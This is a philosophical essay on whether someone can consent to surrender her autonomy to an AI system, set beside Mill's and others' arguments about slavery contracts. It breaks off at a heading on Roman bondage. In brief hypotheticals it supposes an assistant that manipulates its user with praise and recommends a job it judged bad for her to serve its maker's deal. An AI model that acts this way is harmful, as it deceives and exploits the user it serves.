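# Giving Up Autonomy to an AI or a Collective: Whether It Can Be Done, and What Consent to It Would Mean

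## What it means to give up autonomy, and what consent can do

People have personal autonomy when they govern their lives by their own reasons and values. Philosophers mostly discuss how others take it away through coercion, manipulation or oppression, but people also try to give it up. They have handed their choices to masters, religious orders and kings, and some now hand them to machines.

Suppose a woman named Ruth decides that an AI system should make every important decision in her life from now on, including where she lives, what work she does, whether she marries, and whether she has the operation her surgeon recommends. She is forty-four and of sound mind, and she has thought about it for a year. She wants this because she has chosen badly so far and expects the system to choose better. She gives it control of her bank account, tells her doctor and her employer to act on its instructions,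 and signs a paper telling everyone to ignore her if she ever changes her mind.

Ruth's case raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether she can give up her autonomy at all, or will go on making her own decisions however she describes the arrangement. The second is whether her consent is valid on the day she signs, so that the people who carry out the assistant's instructions do her no wrong. The third is whether the paper still binds her three years later, when she wants her life back. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A person can surrender her choices under threat, in which case she has really given them up but her consent is invalid. She can also surrender them freely and still have no obligation to continue the next day.

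### What Ruth would lose

Free will, agency and autonomy are often confused. Free will is the control over one's choices that most philosophers think is necessary for moral responsibility, though they disagree about whether it requires the ability to do otherwise. Agency is the capacity to form intentions and act on them. Autonomy also requires that the reasons behind those intentions be the person's own.

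Agency comes in degrees. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes it as a profile of capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all of this more or less without outside control. On this view, even a robotic vacuum cleaner has some claim to being a low-grade agent. The paper uses "autonomy" for the last of these capacities, as an engineer would. The philosopher's sense is richer because it also involves having values to live by, which a vacuum cleaner lacks. Ruth would keep most of these capacities. If the assistant picks a job in Leeds, she still books the train, plans the move and learns the work.

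Free will is a different matter from autonomy. Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* treats free will as a metaphysical question about causal determination, and autonomy as a normative concept. The essay describes experiments from the 1980s in which the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet recorded the brain preparing a finger movement hundreds of milliseconds before participants reported any intention to move. The results may challenge free will, or they may show only a time lag, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought. Either way, they apply to Ruth equally before and after she signs, so they can't explain what signing changes.

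The three aren't completely separate. One of the four families of theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) is incompatibilist. It holds that if causes outside our control fully explain our actions, then we don't govern ourselves, and mind control is only a vivid example of what is true of everyone. Someone who holds that view will think Ruth has less autonomy to give up than she supposes. For everybody else, a conscript shows how the three can be separate. He forms intentions and carries them out, and a court may rightly blame him for an atrocity, yet the army decides where he lives and what he does all day.

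Autonomy also varies in scope, from local autonomy over a single choice to global autonomy over a whole life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their lives in general but can't control their smoking. Conversely, a slave may have no control over the course of his life but still have local autonomy about particular preferences. Ruth is heading toward a similar pattern, in which she can choose her breakfast but has no say over her career.

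The *Personal Autonomy* entry contains an argument that, in one sense, Ruth can't give up her autonomy. Only the agent can start her own actions, so to form any intention she has to treat her own judgement about what to do as authoritative, even when she judges that she should obey somebody else. When the assistant recommends Leeds, Ruth doesn't go until she concludes that she should follow the recommendation. She can't transfer that authority. But the entry also distinguishes authority from control, with the example of a president who holds office while the army dictates which laws he approves. The argument therefore shows only that Ruth can't stop being the one who acts when she acts. She can still lose nearly all say over what her life contains, especially once the assistant can move her money and accept job offers without any action from her.

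Ruth has autonomy to give up, even if she never had full control. The *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry separates basic autonomy, which any plausible theory must grant to most adults, from an ideal of perfect authenticity that perhaps nobody reaches. Ruth has the basic kind, and that is the kind at stake. Cavalli reports an experiment from Lund University in which participants picked the face they found most attractive and then received a different one. Most failed to notice and went on to explain a choice they had never made. This is evidence against full control, but it doesn't show that Ruth lacks basic autonomy.

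### What consent does

Consent is an act by which a person permits what would otherwise wrong her. It makes a surgeon's cut treatment rather than assault. *Consent and Normativity* treats A's valid consent as changing B's act from impermissible to permissible. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes consent as releasing other people from duties. This matters for Ruth because it is doubtful whether an AI system can owe anyone a duty. She mostly addresses her consent to the human beings who would otherwise wrong her, such as the surgeon, the bank's staff and the managers of the company that runs the assistant.

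The release works only if Ruth is competent, informed and free. Competence, which we assume she has, is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so someone can be competent to choose a flat but not to refuse dialysis.

The requirement that consent be informed is harder to meet. Consent to an operation depends on knowing what it involves, but Ruth is consenting to thousands of decisions whose content nobody knows yet. She can study in advance only how the assistant works, how often it errs, and who can alter it. It is unclear whether that is enough. People do enter open-ended arrangements such as marriage, but they usually keep a way to leave.

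Consent must also be given freely. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, excludes consent obtained by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. If the assistant spent the year talking Ruth into this, and its maker profits from her subscription, the maker can reasonably be accused of undue influence. Simmons also sets a condition on what the person agrees to. Most legal systems refuse to enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely it was made.

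A superior adviser doesn't remove the need for any of this. Modern medical ethics requires informed consent, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* observes, gives a single non-expert, the patient, a veto over some interventions even when many experts disagree with her. Plato drew the opposite lesson from medicine when he argued against democracy, saying that whoever wants to be governed should go to someone able to govern, just as the sick go to a physician. By the standard of medical ethics, the assistant would still need Ruth's permission even if it were far better than she is at choosing careers.

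Normally a person can also withdraw consent, because in consenting she keeps both her right and the power to permit or refuse. Someone who lets a neighbour cut across her garden waives the neighbour's duty to keep out, but she can refuse tomorrow. Her interest in that control also continues after she has said yes; a patient needs it as much halfway through a treatment as before the start. A promise, by contrast, creates a duty in the person who makes it, and only the other party can release her. With her paper, Ruth tries to combine the two by giving other people a permission and promising never to withdraw it.

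### Four ways to hand over a decision

A man who lets an accountant file his taxes has delegated, because the accountant decides on his behalf but he can dismiss the accountant later. A woman who sells her house has alienated it, which means she has given up her right to it for good. Self-binding restricts what a person will be able to choose later, as when a drinker gives a friend his car keys at the start of the evening, or Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast. The friend who keeps the keys is carrying out the drinker's own purpose.

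Deference means adopting another's judgement or instruction in place of one's own, as patients do when they take tablets because the doctor said so. It doesn't require transferring any right, since the patient can still refuse at any moment. Deference can also be reasonable. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate when following it helps a person act on her own reasons better than she would by deciding for herself.

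But Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, distinguishes deferring to someone's judgement from deferring to their will, and the difference matters a good deal for Ruth. In his example, your doctor recommends medicine X, and you then discover from an open email that she holds a grudge against you, believes Y is best for your condition, and wants you on X because it will hurt you. If you respect her expertise, you take Y, because you were deferring to her judgement and not to what she wanted. Garnett reserves the term "practical deference" for deference to someone's will, where B treats A's wanting something as an especially weighty reason in itself to bring it about, whatever it is. A robber's victim also has a reason of this kind, because she would hand over her ring or stand on one leg as readily as give up her purse.

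Garnett's main example is the Deferential Wife, a character the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in the 1970s. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he likes and moves to a new city for his job. She seldom forms interests or values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Nobody forces her to defer to him, and she is proud of doing so.

Suppose Ruth learns from the assistant's logs that it rated the Leeds job as bad for her and recommended it anyway, because its maker has a deal with the employer. If she now declines the job, she was deferring to its judgement about what is good for her, like the patient. If she takes it anyway, she resembles the wife. Even if she is like the patient, her autonomy may still be diminished. Garnett claims only that practical deference is enough to diminish autonomy. He allows that deferring to another's judgements can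 also diminish it, but he offers no theory of when it does.

Ruth's arrangement is an attempt at alienation because, under its last clause, the assistant would ignore her later objections. Without that clause, it would be delegation with a great deal of deference. But even a delegation she can legally revoke may be hard to revoke in practice. After ten years in which the assistant has held every password and Ruth has had no practice at choosing, she may find it about as hard to undo as the sale of a house.

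### Would she still be autonomous?

Theories of autonomy disagree about cases like hers. On procedural accounts, whether a person is autonomous depends on how she formed her choice. On substantive accounts, it also depends on what she chose, or on the conditions she then lives under. Many substantive accounts are "relational", meaning they include a person's social position in the analysis.

Harry Frankfurt's procedural account is the most famous. People have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want not to want it. As the *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* entry summarises Frankfurt, a person acts autonomously when she wants the desire she acts on to be the one that moves her, and identifies with it wholeheartedly. Ruth wants to follow the assistant, wants that desire to move her, and feels no conflict about it. She therefore signs autonomously,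 and she obeys autonomously for as long as she remains wholehearted. On this view, it isn't obvious that she gives up anything.

That should make us suspicious, because of a standard objection to Frankfurt's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes a hypnotist who plants the whole structure of desires in someone's mind, and the victim still passes the test. A more ordinary version would be an assistant that spends a year praising Ruth every time she lets it choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later relied on "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance, but a skilful manipulator could presumably produce that too.

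Gerald Dworkin's account also centres on reflection, but self-rule for him includes deliberation that is independent of manipulation by others. He would want to know whether anyone manipulated Ruth during that year. If no one did, the content of her choice wouldn't count against her, because his account is meant to be neutral among the ways of life that reasonable adults adopt. John Christman looks further into the past. On his test, a competent person is authentic with respect to a desire if she wouldn't feel alienated from it after reflecting on how it developed. Alienation here means judging against the desire or reacting to it with negative emotion. Ruth would therefore meet this condition if seeing exactly how she came to want this wouldn't alienate her from the desire.

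But some influences go too deep for a person to recoil from them. Paul Benson raised this objection to Christman's view with the case of a talented eighteen-year-old student who feels worthless because she lacks the right look. She has absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she wouldn't have resisted them even if she had watched the process happen. A person who grew up asking a machine what to do might be in the same position.

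Marina Oshana holds that autonomy is a global condition that requires actual power over the important matters of one's life, and that a person's attitudes can't make up for its absence. The *Feminist Perspectives* entry quotes her view that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". By the same reasoning, a newly freed prisoner who would rather go back to prison is still autonomous until he is actually inside. Ruth likewise keeps her autonomy while she only wants to surrender it, but loses nearly all of it once she signs and lives under the arrangement. Much then depends on facts such as whether she can still overrule the assistant at the bank. Garnett notes that Oshana also requires immunity to arbitrary interference by others, so the company's position matters too. If the company could change the assistant's instructions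 at will, Ruth would be living under domination even if it never did so.

Natalie Stoljar's objection concerns the values behind a choice. Garnett reads her as one of several theorists for whom the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because her deference rests on false norms. Stoljar had oppressive norms of femininity in mind, so applying the idea to Ruth takes some care. It would seem to apply if Ruth surrenders because she has absorbed the belief that people like her can't manage their own lives, but less so if she merely thinks, perhaps correctly, that the assistant is good at career decisions.

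Catriona Mackenzie suggests that the rival accounts of autonomy describe three dimensions of one concept. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and enact important decisions, and Ruth loses it. Self-governance is having the skills to make them, which she keeps at first. Self-authorization is regarding oneself as having the authority to decide, and Ruth's case is unusual because she claims that authority once in order to renounce it permanently. Mackenzie's scheme clarifies where the accounts disagree, but it doesn't specify which dimensions are necessary for autonomy, so it can't settle whether Ruth is autonomous overall.

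Each side has a serious objection to the other. Critics of Oshana, Christman among them, say that she builds an egalitarian ideal into the definition of autonomy, and that it is disrespectful to tell a competent woman that her endorsement of her own life doesn't count. Critics of the procedural view think any theory that counts the Deferential Wife as autonomous must be wrong. Khader (2020) points out that feminist theorists don't share intuitions about the woman who endorses wifely submission, which suggests that more examples like hers won't help resolve the dispute.

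Garnett's diagnosis seems more useful. If autonomy means rule by one's own self, it is compatible with any set of values, since human psychology is plastic enough for even a person's deepest values to be deferential. If it means something else, theorists need to explain why having bad values is a failure of self-government in particular. Someone who believes she should sell herself into servitude tomorrow may not be self-governed for long, but that is no reason to doubt she is self-governed today. Garnett understands self-rule as the absence of rule by others, and he judges the choice separately from the life chosen. A person can therefore choose a deferential life with full autonomy, even though she will have less autonomy while living it.

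This resolves much of the disagreement over Ruth, but not all of it. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, defends the "choice not to choose" and holds that submission is compatible with autonomy as long as it shows enough competence and authorization "at its inception and / or its continuation". The "and / or" leaves open whether these conditions must still be met after the initial choice. If meeting them at inception is enough, Ruth's one good decision covers everything that follows, including the years in which she regrets it. If they must continue to be met, she remains autonomous only while she keeps renewing the choice, and her autonomy doesn't support the clause about ignoring her.

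### Using consent to end autonomy

Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, reports that when philosophers explain the power of consent, the value they cite by far most often is the promotion and protection of the consenting person's autonomy. That explanation works well for surgery and for the neighbour in the garden, but in Ruth's case it supports opposite conclusions. If respecting her autonomy means honouring her decisions, people should honour this one, and anyone who overrides it for her own good treats her as unfit to decide. But if it means protecting her continued power to decide, people should disregard her consent, because it would undermine the value that gave it force.

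Binding oneself can be compatible with autonomy. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, finds nothing in the usual conceptions of autonomy that stops people from taking on binding obligations after critical reflection, and a life without promises would hardly be freer. John Stuart Mill thought people could bind themselves, but not to the point of selling themselves into slavery. Simmons mentions two possible grounds for the legal rule: that some rights are inalienable, or that creating a moral obligation to do something immoral is a contradiction. The first doesn't explain why a person can't give up these rights when she can give up her house. The second assumes that the arrangement is immoral, which is the point in dispute in Ruth's case.

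On the more common view, autonomy gives consent its force, which raises the question of whether a person can use consent to end her autonomy. Healey (2016), in *The Power of Consent*, instead explains that force by the interests of agents. This might avoid the difficulty, but we would still have to ask whether Ruth can trade her interest in running her own life for better results. She says that the surrender is in her interest, and she may be right about the careers.

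## The contract to become a slave

John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could permanently trade away control of his own life. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he considers a man who sells himself as a slave. English courts would have treated the sale as void, and Mill agreed with them. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the book, which argues that society should not interfere with an adult's choices for his own good. The man is an adult who chose freely and harmed nobody else. Most philosophers share Mill's conclusion, but they give very different reasons for it, and some of those reasons would rule out much more than slavery.

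### Mill's argument

In Mill's order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Society leaves a person's voluntary acts alone, when they harm nobody else, out of regard for his liberty.
2. His choice is evidence that the thing chosen is desirable to him, or at least endurable, and his good usually goes best when he pursues it by his own means.
3. By selling himself as a slave, he gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act.
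4. The sale therefore defeats the purpose that justified letting him dispose of himself.
5. Since he can't leave afterwards, his staying is no evidence that the life suits him.
6. So the principle of liberty doesn't require anyone to uphold the sale.

Premises 3 and 4 concern the purpose of liberty, and they are the basis for Mill's line that the principle of freedom can't require a man to be "free not to be free". Premise 5 concerns evidence, and it is probably the stronger part of the argument. A servant who could leave any day but stays for twenty years gives some evidence every day that he prefers staying, while a man who sold himself into slavery gave such evidence only on the day of the sale, before he had lived as a slave.

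Premise 3 is also weaker than it seems. Lovett, in *Mill on consensual domination*, attributes to Mill a negative conception of liberty, on which a person is free to the extent that others don't interfere with him. On this view, a slave whose master is too lazy to give orders would keep most of his liberty, even though the master could start giving orders at any time. But the slave still couldn't leave, so premise 5 holds for him too.

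Gerald Dworkin built a general rule on the purpose argument, that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person in question (quoted in Sneddon 2001, *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*). He thought the rule also covered seatbelt and motorcycle helmet laws and fluoride in the water. The rule seems to cover too much, because it would also let the state stop a man from spending his whole inheritance at thirty, which would considerably narrow his later choices. Mill certainly didn't want the state to do that. Pérez Salazar (2021), in *Mill on Slavery, Property Rights and Paternalism*, thinks Dworkin probably went beyond Mill's intent.

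### Marriage and the army

Critics ask why Mill's argument against slavery contracts wouldn't also rule out every long commitment. The philosopher C. L. Ten, for example, observed that liberty of contract already allows people to give up part of their freedom.

Mill acknowledges that his reasons against slavery contracts are "evidently of far wider application", though the necessities of life limit them, since people constantly have to accept some restriction on their freedom. He even says that perhaps every contract, except those about money or money's worth, should leave a person some liberty to change his mind.

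Mill accepted that this included marriage. Wilhelm von Humboldt, a Prussian writer he admired, held that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring the wish to. Mill thought the question was more complicated, because a person who has encouraged someone else to build a life around a promise acquires new obligations to them, and children create more. He thought these obligations should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave, but that they make a great difference to whether leaving is morally right.

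The marriages of Mill's day failed his test. Pérez Salazar shows from Mill's later book *The Subjection of Women* that a wife who left could take neither her property nor her children, and that her husband could force her to return. Mill called her a willing slave. So his argument does count against marriage without an exit, which he would have regarded as a point in its favour, but not against marriage that allows divorce.

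Enlistment is a harder case for Mill. A soldier who signs up for six years can't resign in the second, so the fact that he stays isn't evidence that the army suits him. Yet he will get his liberty back, so premise 3 isn't true of him. Mill's best answer comes from his restriction to "things which concern no third party". A soldier who walks off in wartime endangers other people, and society may hold him to his post for their sake. That would justify enlistment, but largely on grounds other than the soldier's consent.

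Ten proposed a narrower version of Mill's argument. As Pérez Salazar explains it, a contract to become a slave differs from other contracts because it irrevocably removes the choice to return to freedom. Servitude that had a fixed term, or that let the slave reclaim his liberty at intervals, would resemble other contracts that limit freedom. On this view, people have a right to make mistakes, but they can't give up the possibility of correcting them.

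This position is attractive, but Mill didn't quite hold it. In 1871 he wrote to the American economist Henry George about "coolie" contracts, which bound Chinese labourers to particular employers. Pérez Salazar says these contracts ran for a fixed term, after which the worker could go home or settle. Mill called them compulsory labour, "that is, slavery".

### Does the contract destroy one of its parties?

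An older argument is that the contract contradicts itself. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that a man may make himself a slave, and inferred that a whole people may do the same. In *Of the Social Contract*, Rousseau replied that to renounce liberty is to renounce being a man, and that "for him who renounces everything no indemnity is possible". A sale needs a price, but a slave who owns nothing can't keep one, because whatever the master pays him belongs to the master again.

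The argument about the price doesn't cover cases where the master pays someone else. A father might sell himself so that the master will feed his children. He gets what he bargained for, and owning him doesn't let the master take it back.

Immanuel Kant's version concerns the person rather than the price. In a passage quoted in Ellerman's *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, he held that a man's ownership of himself could not be ended by any legal act, whether his own or someone else's. Ellerman also quotes the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who argued that if a man could give up his personality he would become a lifeless thing, and that a thing can't make a promise or owe anything. The contract would therefore contradict itself, because the slave would have to be a person in order to owe obedience, and also not be one.

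A contract can end the existence of one of its parties without contradiction. When two companies merge, one of them may cease to exist under an agreement it signed, and this does not make the merger void. Kant's defender can answer that the vanished company has nothing left to do under the agreement, whereas the slave must go on performing every day. That reply seems right, but it works only against a contract that removes all of the slave's legal personality.

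Defenders of servitude noticed this centuries ago. John Locke denied that a man could give a master absolute power over him, including the power to kill him. But he accepted an agreement to obey a master whose power was limited, and called this "drudgery". William Blackstone, the English jurist, likewise rejected absolute slavery but accepted service for life, which he compared to a lifelong apprenticeship. A servant for life who can sue his master for withholding food or beating him is still a legal person, so Kant's contradiction doesn't arise, although the servant may be almost as badly off as a slave.

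### The hired criminal

One of Ellerman's arguments doesn't depend on the servitude being total. Suppose a man hires a driver for a bank robbery. The driver can't excuse himself by telling the court that he was temporarily his employer's tool and that only his employer is responsible. Both are guilty, because the driver decided to drive, and deciding to obey an order to do something is one way of deciding to do it.

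Ellerman thinks a person can obey an employer or a master but can't voluntarily transfer responsibility for his actions to either, whether or not the work is legal. But a slavery contract gives the person the legal role of a thing, and the legal system then treats his obedience as if he had become one. Ellerman concludes that such a contract is void because the legal status it creates doesn't match the facts.

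American slave law contained this mismatch. One judge before the Civil War wrote that slaves were rational beings and therefore persons when they committed crimes, but things in civil acts such as making a contract. Ellerman finds the same problem in the old English marriage contract, which suspended a wife's separate legal existence although she remained as competent as before.

The idea has religious roots. Martin Luther argued that nobody can believe or disbelieve on another's behalf, so a ruler who compels belief gets only outward conformity. The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson, in a book published in 1755, after his death, generalised this into a test for rights. He argued that although a man can hand over his goods, he can't change his judgements at another person's pleasure, so his right of private judgement is "unalienable". Ellerman wants to apply the test to action as well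 as belief.

The argument rules out ordinary jobs as well as slavery contracts, a conclusion most people will reject. As Ellerman points out in *Inalienable Rights*, a person can't transfer responsibility for an hour any more than for a lifetime. He accepts this conclusion and wants firms whose workers are their members. Readers who see nothing inherently wrong with working for wages will take it as evidence that a premise is false.

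Ellerman's premise that a slavery contract has to transfer responsibility is doubtful. A master mainly wants obedience and a right to compel it, and he can have both while the slave remains responsible for his own actions. A soldier, for example, is responsible for an atrocity he commits but may still have a duty to obey lawful orders. Ellerman can reply that an owner also gets the power to treat a thinking adult as property. This objection is serious, but it depends on the moral claim that the law ought to treat people as what they are, which the robbery example alone doesn't establish.

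Ellerman imagines a computer in someone's brain that lets an outside user take over the body at the flip of a switch. He grants that the person would temporarily stop being a responsible agent. Classifying the person legally as a thing would then match the facts, so the responsibility argument would provide little reason to reject a contract to use the device, even though many people would find such a contract more disturbing than ordinary servitude.

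### Sneddon's deep autonomy

Sneddon thinks Mill and Dworkin were wrong to make freedom the central value. In his view, freedom is only a means to autonomy, which he divides into two kinds. Shallow autonomy concerns single choices that pass Frankfurt's test, such as drinking a coffee one wants to want. Deep autonomy is self-rule, which means reflecting on whether one's desires are worth having and which values to live by, and directing one's life accordingly.

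A patient who lets her physician decide on her treatment gives up some autonomous choices, but she may still be ruling herself well, since good health will help her carry out her plans. When autonomous choice conflicts with self-rule, which Sneddon calls deep autonomy, he gives priority to self-rule.

He then argues that a person can't sell her right to self-rule. The right depends on her capacity for reflection, which depends on the structure of her brain. Moral properties can't change unless some non-moral property changes too, and signing a contract doesn't alter her brain. So she still has the same claim to run her life as her master has to run his. Treating her as if she didn't would treat equals unequally, which is unjust even if she asked for it.

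But a signature is also a non-moral fact, and it can change people's rights. When a woman sells her house, she loses the right to live there even though her brain stays the same. Sneddon must also claim that the right to self-rule, unlike the right to a house, belongs to anyone with the capacity for it, whatever she has agreed to. He may well be right, but the dependence of moral facts on physical ones doesn't prove that the right is inalienable, since he has to assume that agreement can't affect it.

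Unlike Mill's account, Sneddon's explains why freeing a dying slave seems to correct a wrong even though it can't give him any more choices. Sneddon says that the master has at last acknowledged the slave's authority over his own life.

### Impossible, or possible but void

These arguments support two different claims. One is that a contract to surrender oneself fails because it promises something impossible. The other is that people can surrender themselves, but others shouldn't treat the surrender as binding.

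Ellerman is right that people can't transfer responsibility for what they do, just as Ruth can't stop being the one who acts. But she can still lose control of her life, as slaves did, and there would be no need for a law against this if it were impossible.

The last thing she might surrender is her right to take control back. Kant and Sneddon hold that she keeps this right whatever she signs, so a master can violate it but can't acquire it. Mill argues more modestly that regard for a man's liberty no longer supports holding him to the sale of himself, even if such a sale is possible. Arguments from doubtful consent or bad consequences also allow that somebody could make the contract and carry it out, but they give reasons for a court to release him anyway.

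### Doubtful consent and bad consequences

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg opposed paternalism toward people whose choices are voluntary, and he thought a slavery contract might in principle be such a choice. But he argued that a wish to become a slave is so unusual that we should doubt it is voluntary. Testing each case would be expensive and sometimes give the wrong result, and wrongly approving a contract would leave someone enslaved for life. So the state may presume that such contracts are involuntary and refuse them all.

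Pérez Salazar gives Richard Arneson's reading of Feinberg's criteria for a voluntary choice. The person must be competent and free from duress and subtler manipulation, such as hypnotic suggestion. The choice must not be made out of ignorance or a mistaken belief about the consequences, or in circumstances that temporarily distort the person's judgement. Ruth does well on most of these, but the condition about consequences is as hard for her to meet as informed consent was.

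Feinberg avoids calling anyone irrational merely for wanting to serve, but his view depends on how good the tests are. If a panel of psychiatrists could reliably identify the few people who understood the contract and wanted it, the reason for refusing them would disappear. Many people would still object to enforcing the contract, which suggests that doubtful consent isn't their only concern. The presumption applies to the day of signing, so it gives no separate reason to release someone who plainly chose well and then changed his mind.

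Fuchs (2001), in *Autonomy, Slavery, and Mill's Critique of Paternalism*, defends Mill as a consistent utilitarian, who judges acts and rules by their effects on well-being. Critics had said that Mill abandons utility when he condemns the slavery contract and treats autonomy as the greatest good in itself. Fuchs replies that Mill connects autonomy with utility and implicitly uses at least three senses of "autonomy". If running one's own life is a large part of living well, a contract that gives up that control will rarely do more good than harm.

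Mill gives reasons that fit this reading in *Principles of Political Economy*. He says the law should be "extremely jealous" of permanent commitments and should refuse them when the person signing can't competently judge what they involve. If the law does allow one, it should make sure that the parties have thought carefully, and let an impartial authority release them for good cause. Pérez Salazar adds that the parties are very unequal, because the master can free his slave whenever he likes but the slave can't free himself.

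A utilitarian has to admit that some slavery contracts might turn out well. A man who manages his affairs badly might be happier with a kind master. The best utilitarian answer is that courts can't identify those cases in advance, so banning all slavery contracts does more good than trying to allow only the beneficial ones. That is plausible, but it depends on how people and courts behave, and it could be false in some society or for some unusually reliable master.

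### The case for allowing it

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick was willing to allow the contract. On whether a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, he wrote, "I believe that it would" (quoted by Ellerman). He reasoned that a person's rights are his own, and that others wrong him when they infringe those rights without his consent. If he may give up any one of them by agreement, there seems to be no reason he may not give up all of them. Walter Block, another libertarian, says the only problem with historical slavery was that it was compulsory.

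Ellerman replies with a story about a man who envies his rich neighbour's dogs. He contracts to become one of them, in exchange for several walks a day and a piece of meat for dinner. He is free to sleep in the kennel, but the neighbour tires of him and has him put down. Nearly everyone would call that murder, even though the man had agreed to be a dog. Nozick could object that the contract didn't cover killing, but most of us would still call it murder if it did. A libertarian who agrees accepts that people keep at least one right even if they consent to give it up. Nozick himself reportedly admitted late in life that some rights should be inalienable.

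The dog story works best against total ownership. Mill has a better reply to the libertarian who defends a contract for a lifetime's labour. Nobody has to interfere while both parties want the arrangement, but if the servant leaves, the master needs constables to bring him back. A principle against interfering with people doesn't entitle the master to the constables' help. The libertarian will say, correctly, that the state enforces other contracts by force. But it can usually protect the disappointed party by awarding money instead of making anyone return to work.

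The economist Frank Knight complained that refusing to allow such contracts puts workers at a disadvantage. A person who owns land can borrow against it, but one whose only asset is his ability to work can't sell or mortgage his future labour. Knight thought that workers who could do so would be more secure, in the sense in which a slave is secure. The poor would be the most tempted by this, and would also find it hardest to escape a bad master. Arneson worries that liberty in general may leave the least able worse off. Mill's usual answer is that people learn from their mistakes, but someone who learns that becoming a slave was a mistake can't undo it.

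Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, makes a more careful case that the state ought to permit slavery contracts. He argues that a person can waive both his right not to be enslaved and his right to withhold benefits from others, and that waiving them together doesn't violate anyone's rights. He adds that it isn't clear that the contract is exploitative, and that there is a general presumption in favour of liberty of contract. He denies that consent to such a contract must be involuntary or irrational, or that carrying it out is logically impossible. He also holds that bad consequences alone aren't enough for a liberal to disallow it.

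Kershnar is right on several of these points, but someone who waives a right can normally change her mind later, as with the neighbour in the garden. A slavery contract has to remove that power as well, since a slave who could end the waiver would be a servant free to leave. Showing that each right can be waived therefore doesn't show that a person can give up the power to stop waiving it. Kershnar needs a further argument for that, and a presumption for liberty of contract doesn't provide one, because people disagree about whether that liberty extends to ending one's own liberty.

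Kershnar suggests one practical use for a slavery contract. An offender agrees to be enslaved, and in return the victim's agent or the state gives up its claim to punish him harshly. The offender resembles Locke's captive, who has forfeited his life and serves his captor instead of dying. His agreement may be no less voluntary than an ordinary plea bargain. But he is choosing between two ways of losing his liberty, so his case is weak evidence on whether a free person can sell hers.

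### Refusing to enforce the contract

A state can do three things about such a contract. It can enforce the contract, which means catching runaways. It can forbid the contract, which means punishing people for making one. Or it can refuse to enforce the contract, so that the parties may live as master and slave for as long as they both like, but the courts won't help the master if the slave leaves. Pérez Salazar compares the last option to the law in places where gambling is legal but nobody can sue for a gambling debt.

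He argues that Mill's passage concerns only enforcement. Mill says the engagement would be "null and void; neither enforced by law nor by opinion", but he never says that the state should stop anyone from living as a slave. If this reading is right, much of the dispute about Mill's paternalism is irrelevant. On Dworkin's definition, paternalism requires interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, and a court that declines to force a servant to return hardly seems to interfere with him.

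This is mostly convincing, but refusing to enforce the contract isn't neutral either, because it denies a person the power to make a promise that others can count on. A master who knows that his slave may leave next week will pay less for him. Even so, refusing to enforce the contract restricts a person much less than prohibiting it would, because she can still do everything she planned except hold her later self to the plan.

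Refusing to enforce a contract may also be too weak to protect anyone. In the letter about coolie contracts, Mill noted that people made them even though they were legally invalid, and he wanted to make entering into them a crime. A labourer far from home may not know that his contract is void, or may have no money for the passage back. With the phrase "nor by opinion", Mill also opposed enforcement by social pressure. Pérez Salazar connects the phrase with Harriet Taylor, whom Mill later married. She probably stayed with her first husband partly because of how polite society would have treated her if she had divorced him.

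### Four contracts

Suppose a builder offers a carpenter four contracts. The first is a job for one year, which he can quit if he pays for any loss his quitting causes. The second is an indenture for ten years, during which constables will bring him back if he leaves. The third is service for life, with the right to leave on a month's notice. The fourth is service for life with no right to leave.

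Ellerman's argument applies to all four contracts, including the one-year job, because the carpenter remains responsible for his work however long he has agreed to do it. The other arguments give no reason to refuse that first contract.

Mill's point about evidence begins to apply at the indenture. In the sixth year, the carpenter's presence in the workshop no longer shows that he wants to be there. Feinberg's doubts begin to apply too, since a man can easily misjudge what his eighth year will be like, and he can't correct the mistake. A utilitarian also has to start counting the harm of trapping him, though a short indenture might be worth it if it paid for his passage out of a famine. Whether Sneddon's argument applies depends on how much the builder controls. The carpenter still directs his own life if the builder decides only what he makes, but if the builder also decides where he lives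 and whom he marries, the indenture denies him self-rule for ten years.

Most of the objections don't apply to the third contract, even though it lasts much longer. The carpenter who stays for forty years has kept choosing to stay, and if he made a mistake, he loses only a month. The same objections apply again to the extent that he can't leave in practice, for example because the builder holds his savings.

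Mill's point about the purpose of liberty and Ten's objection to irrevocable servitude apply only to the fourth contract. Sneddon's argument clearly applies to it if the service covers the carpenter's whole life, and Feinberg's presumption is strongest here. Even then, Rousseau's and Kant's objections apply only if the carpenter also loses every other right. If he can still own his tools and sue the builder for a beating, his condition is what Locke called drudgery. Nozick and Kershnar would allow all four contracts.

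Ruth's paper belongs with the fourth contract because of its last clause. If everyone ignored that clause, she would have something like the third contract, and she could go on obeying the assistant for the rest of her life.

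## People who sold themselves into bondage, and the laws against it

People have made real contracts much like the carpenter's fourth. They sold or gave themselves into bondage in the Roman Empire, medieval Europe, Muscovy (the Russian state centred on Moscow), and the American South just before the Civil War. The terms varied, as did the pressures to accept them.

### Rome and early medieval Europe

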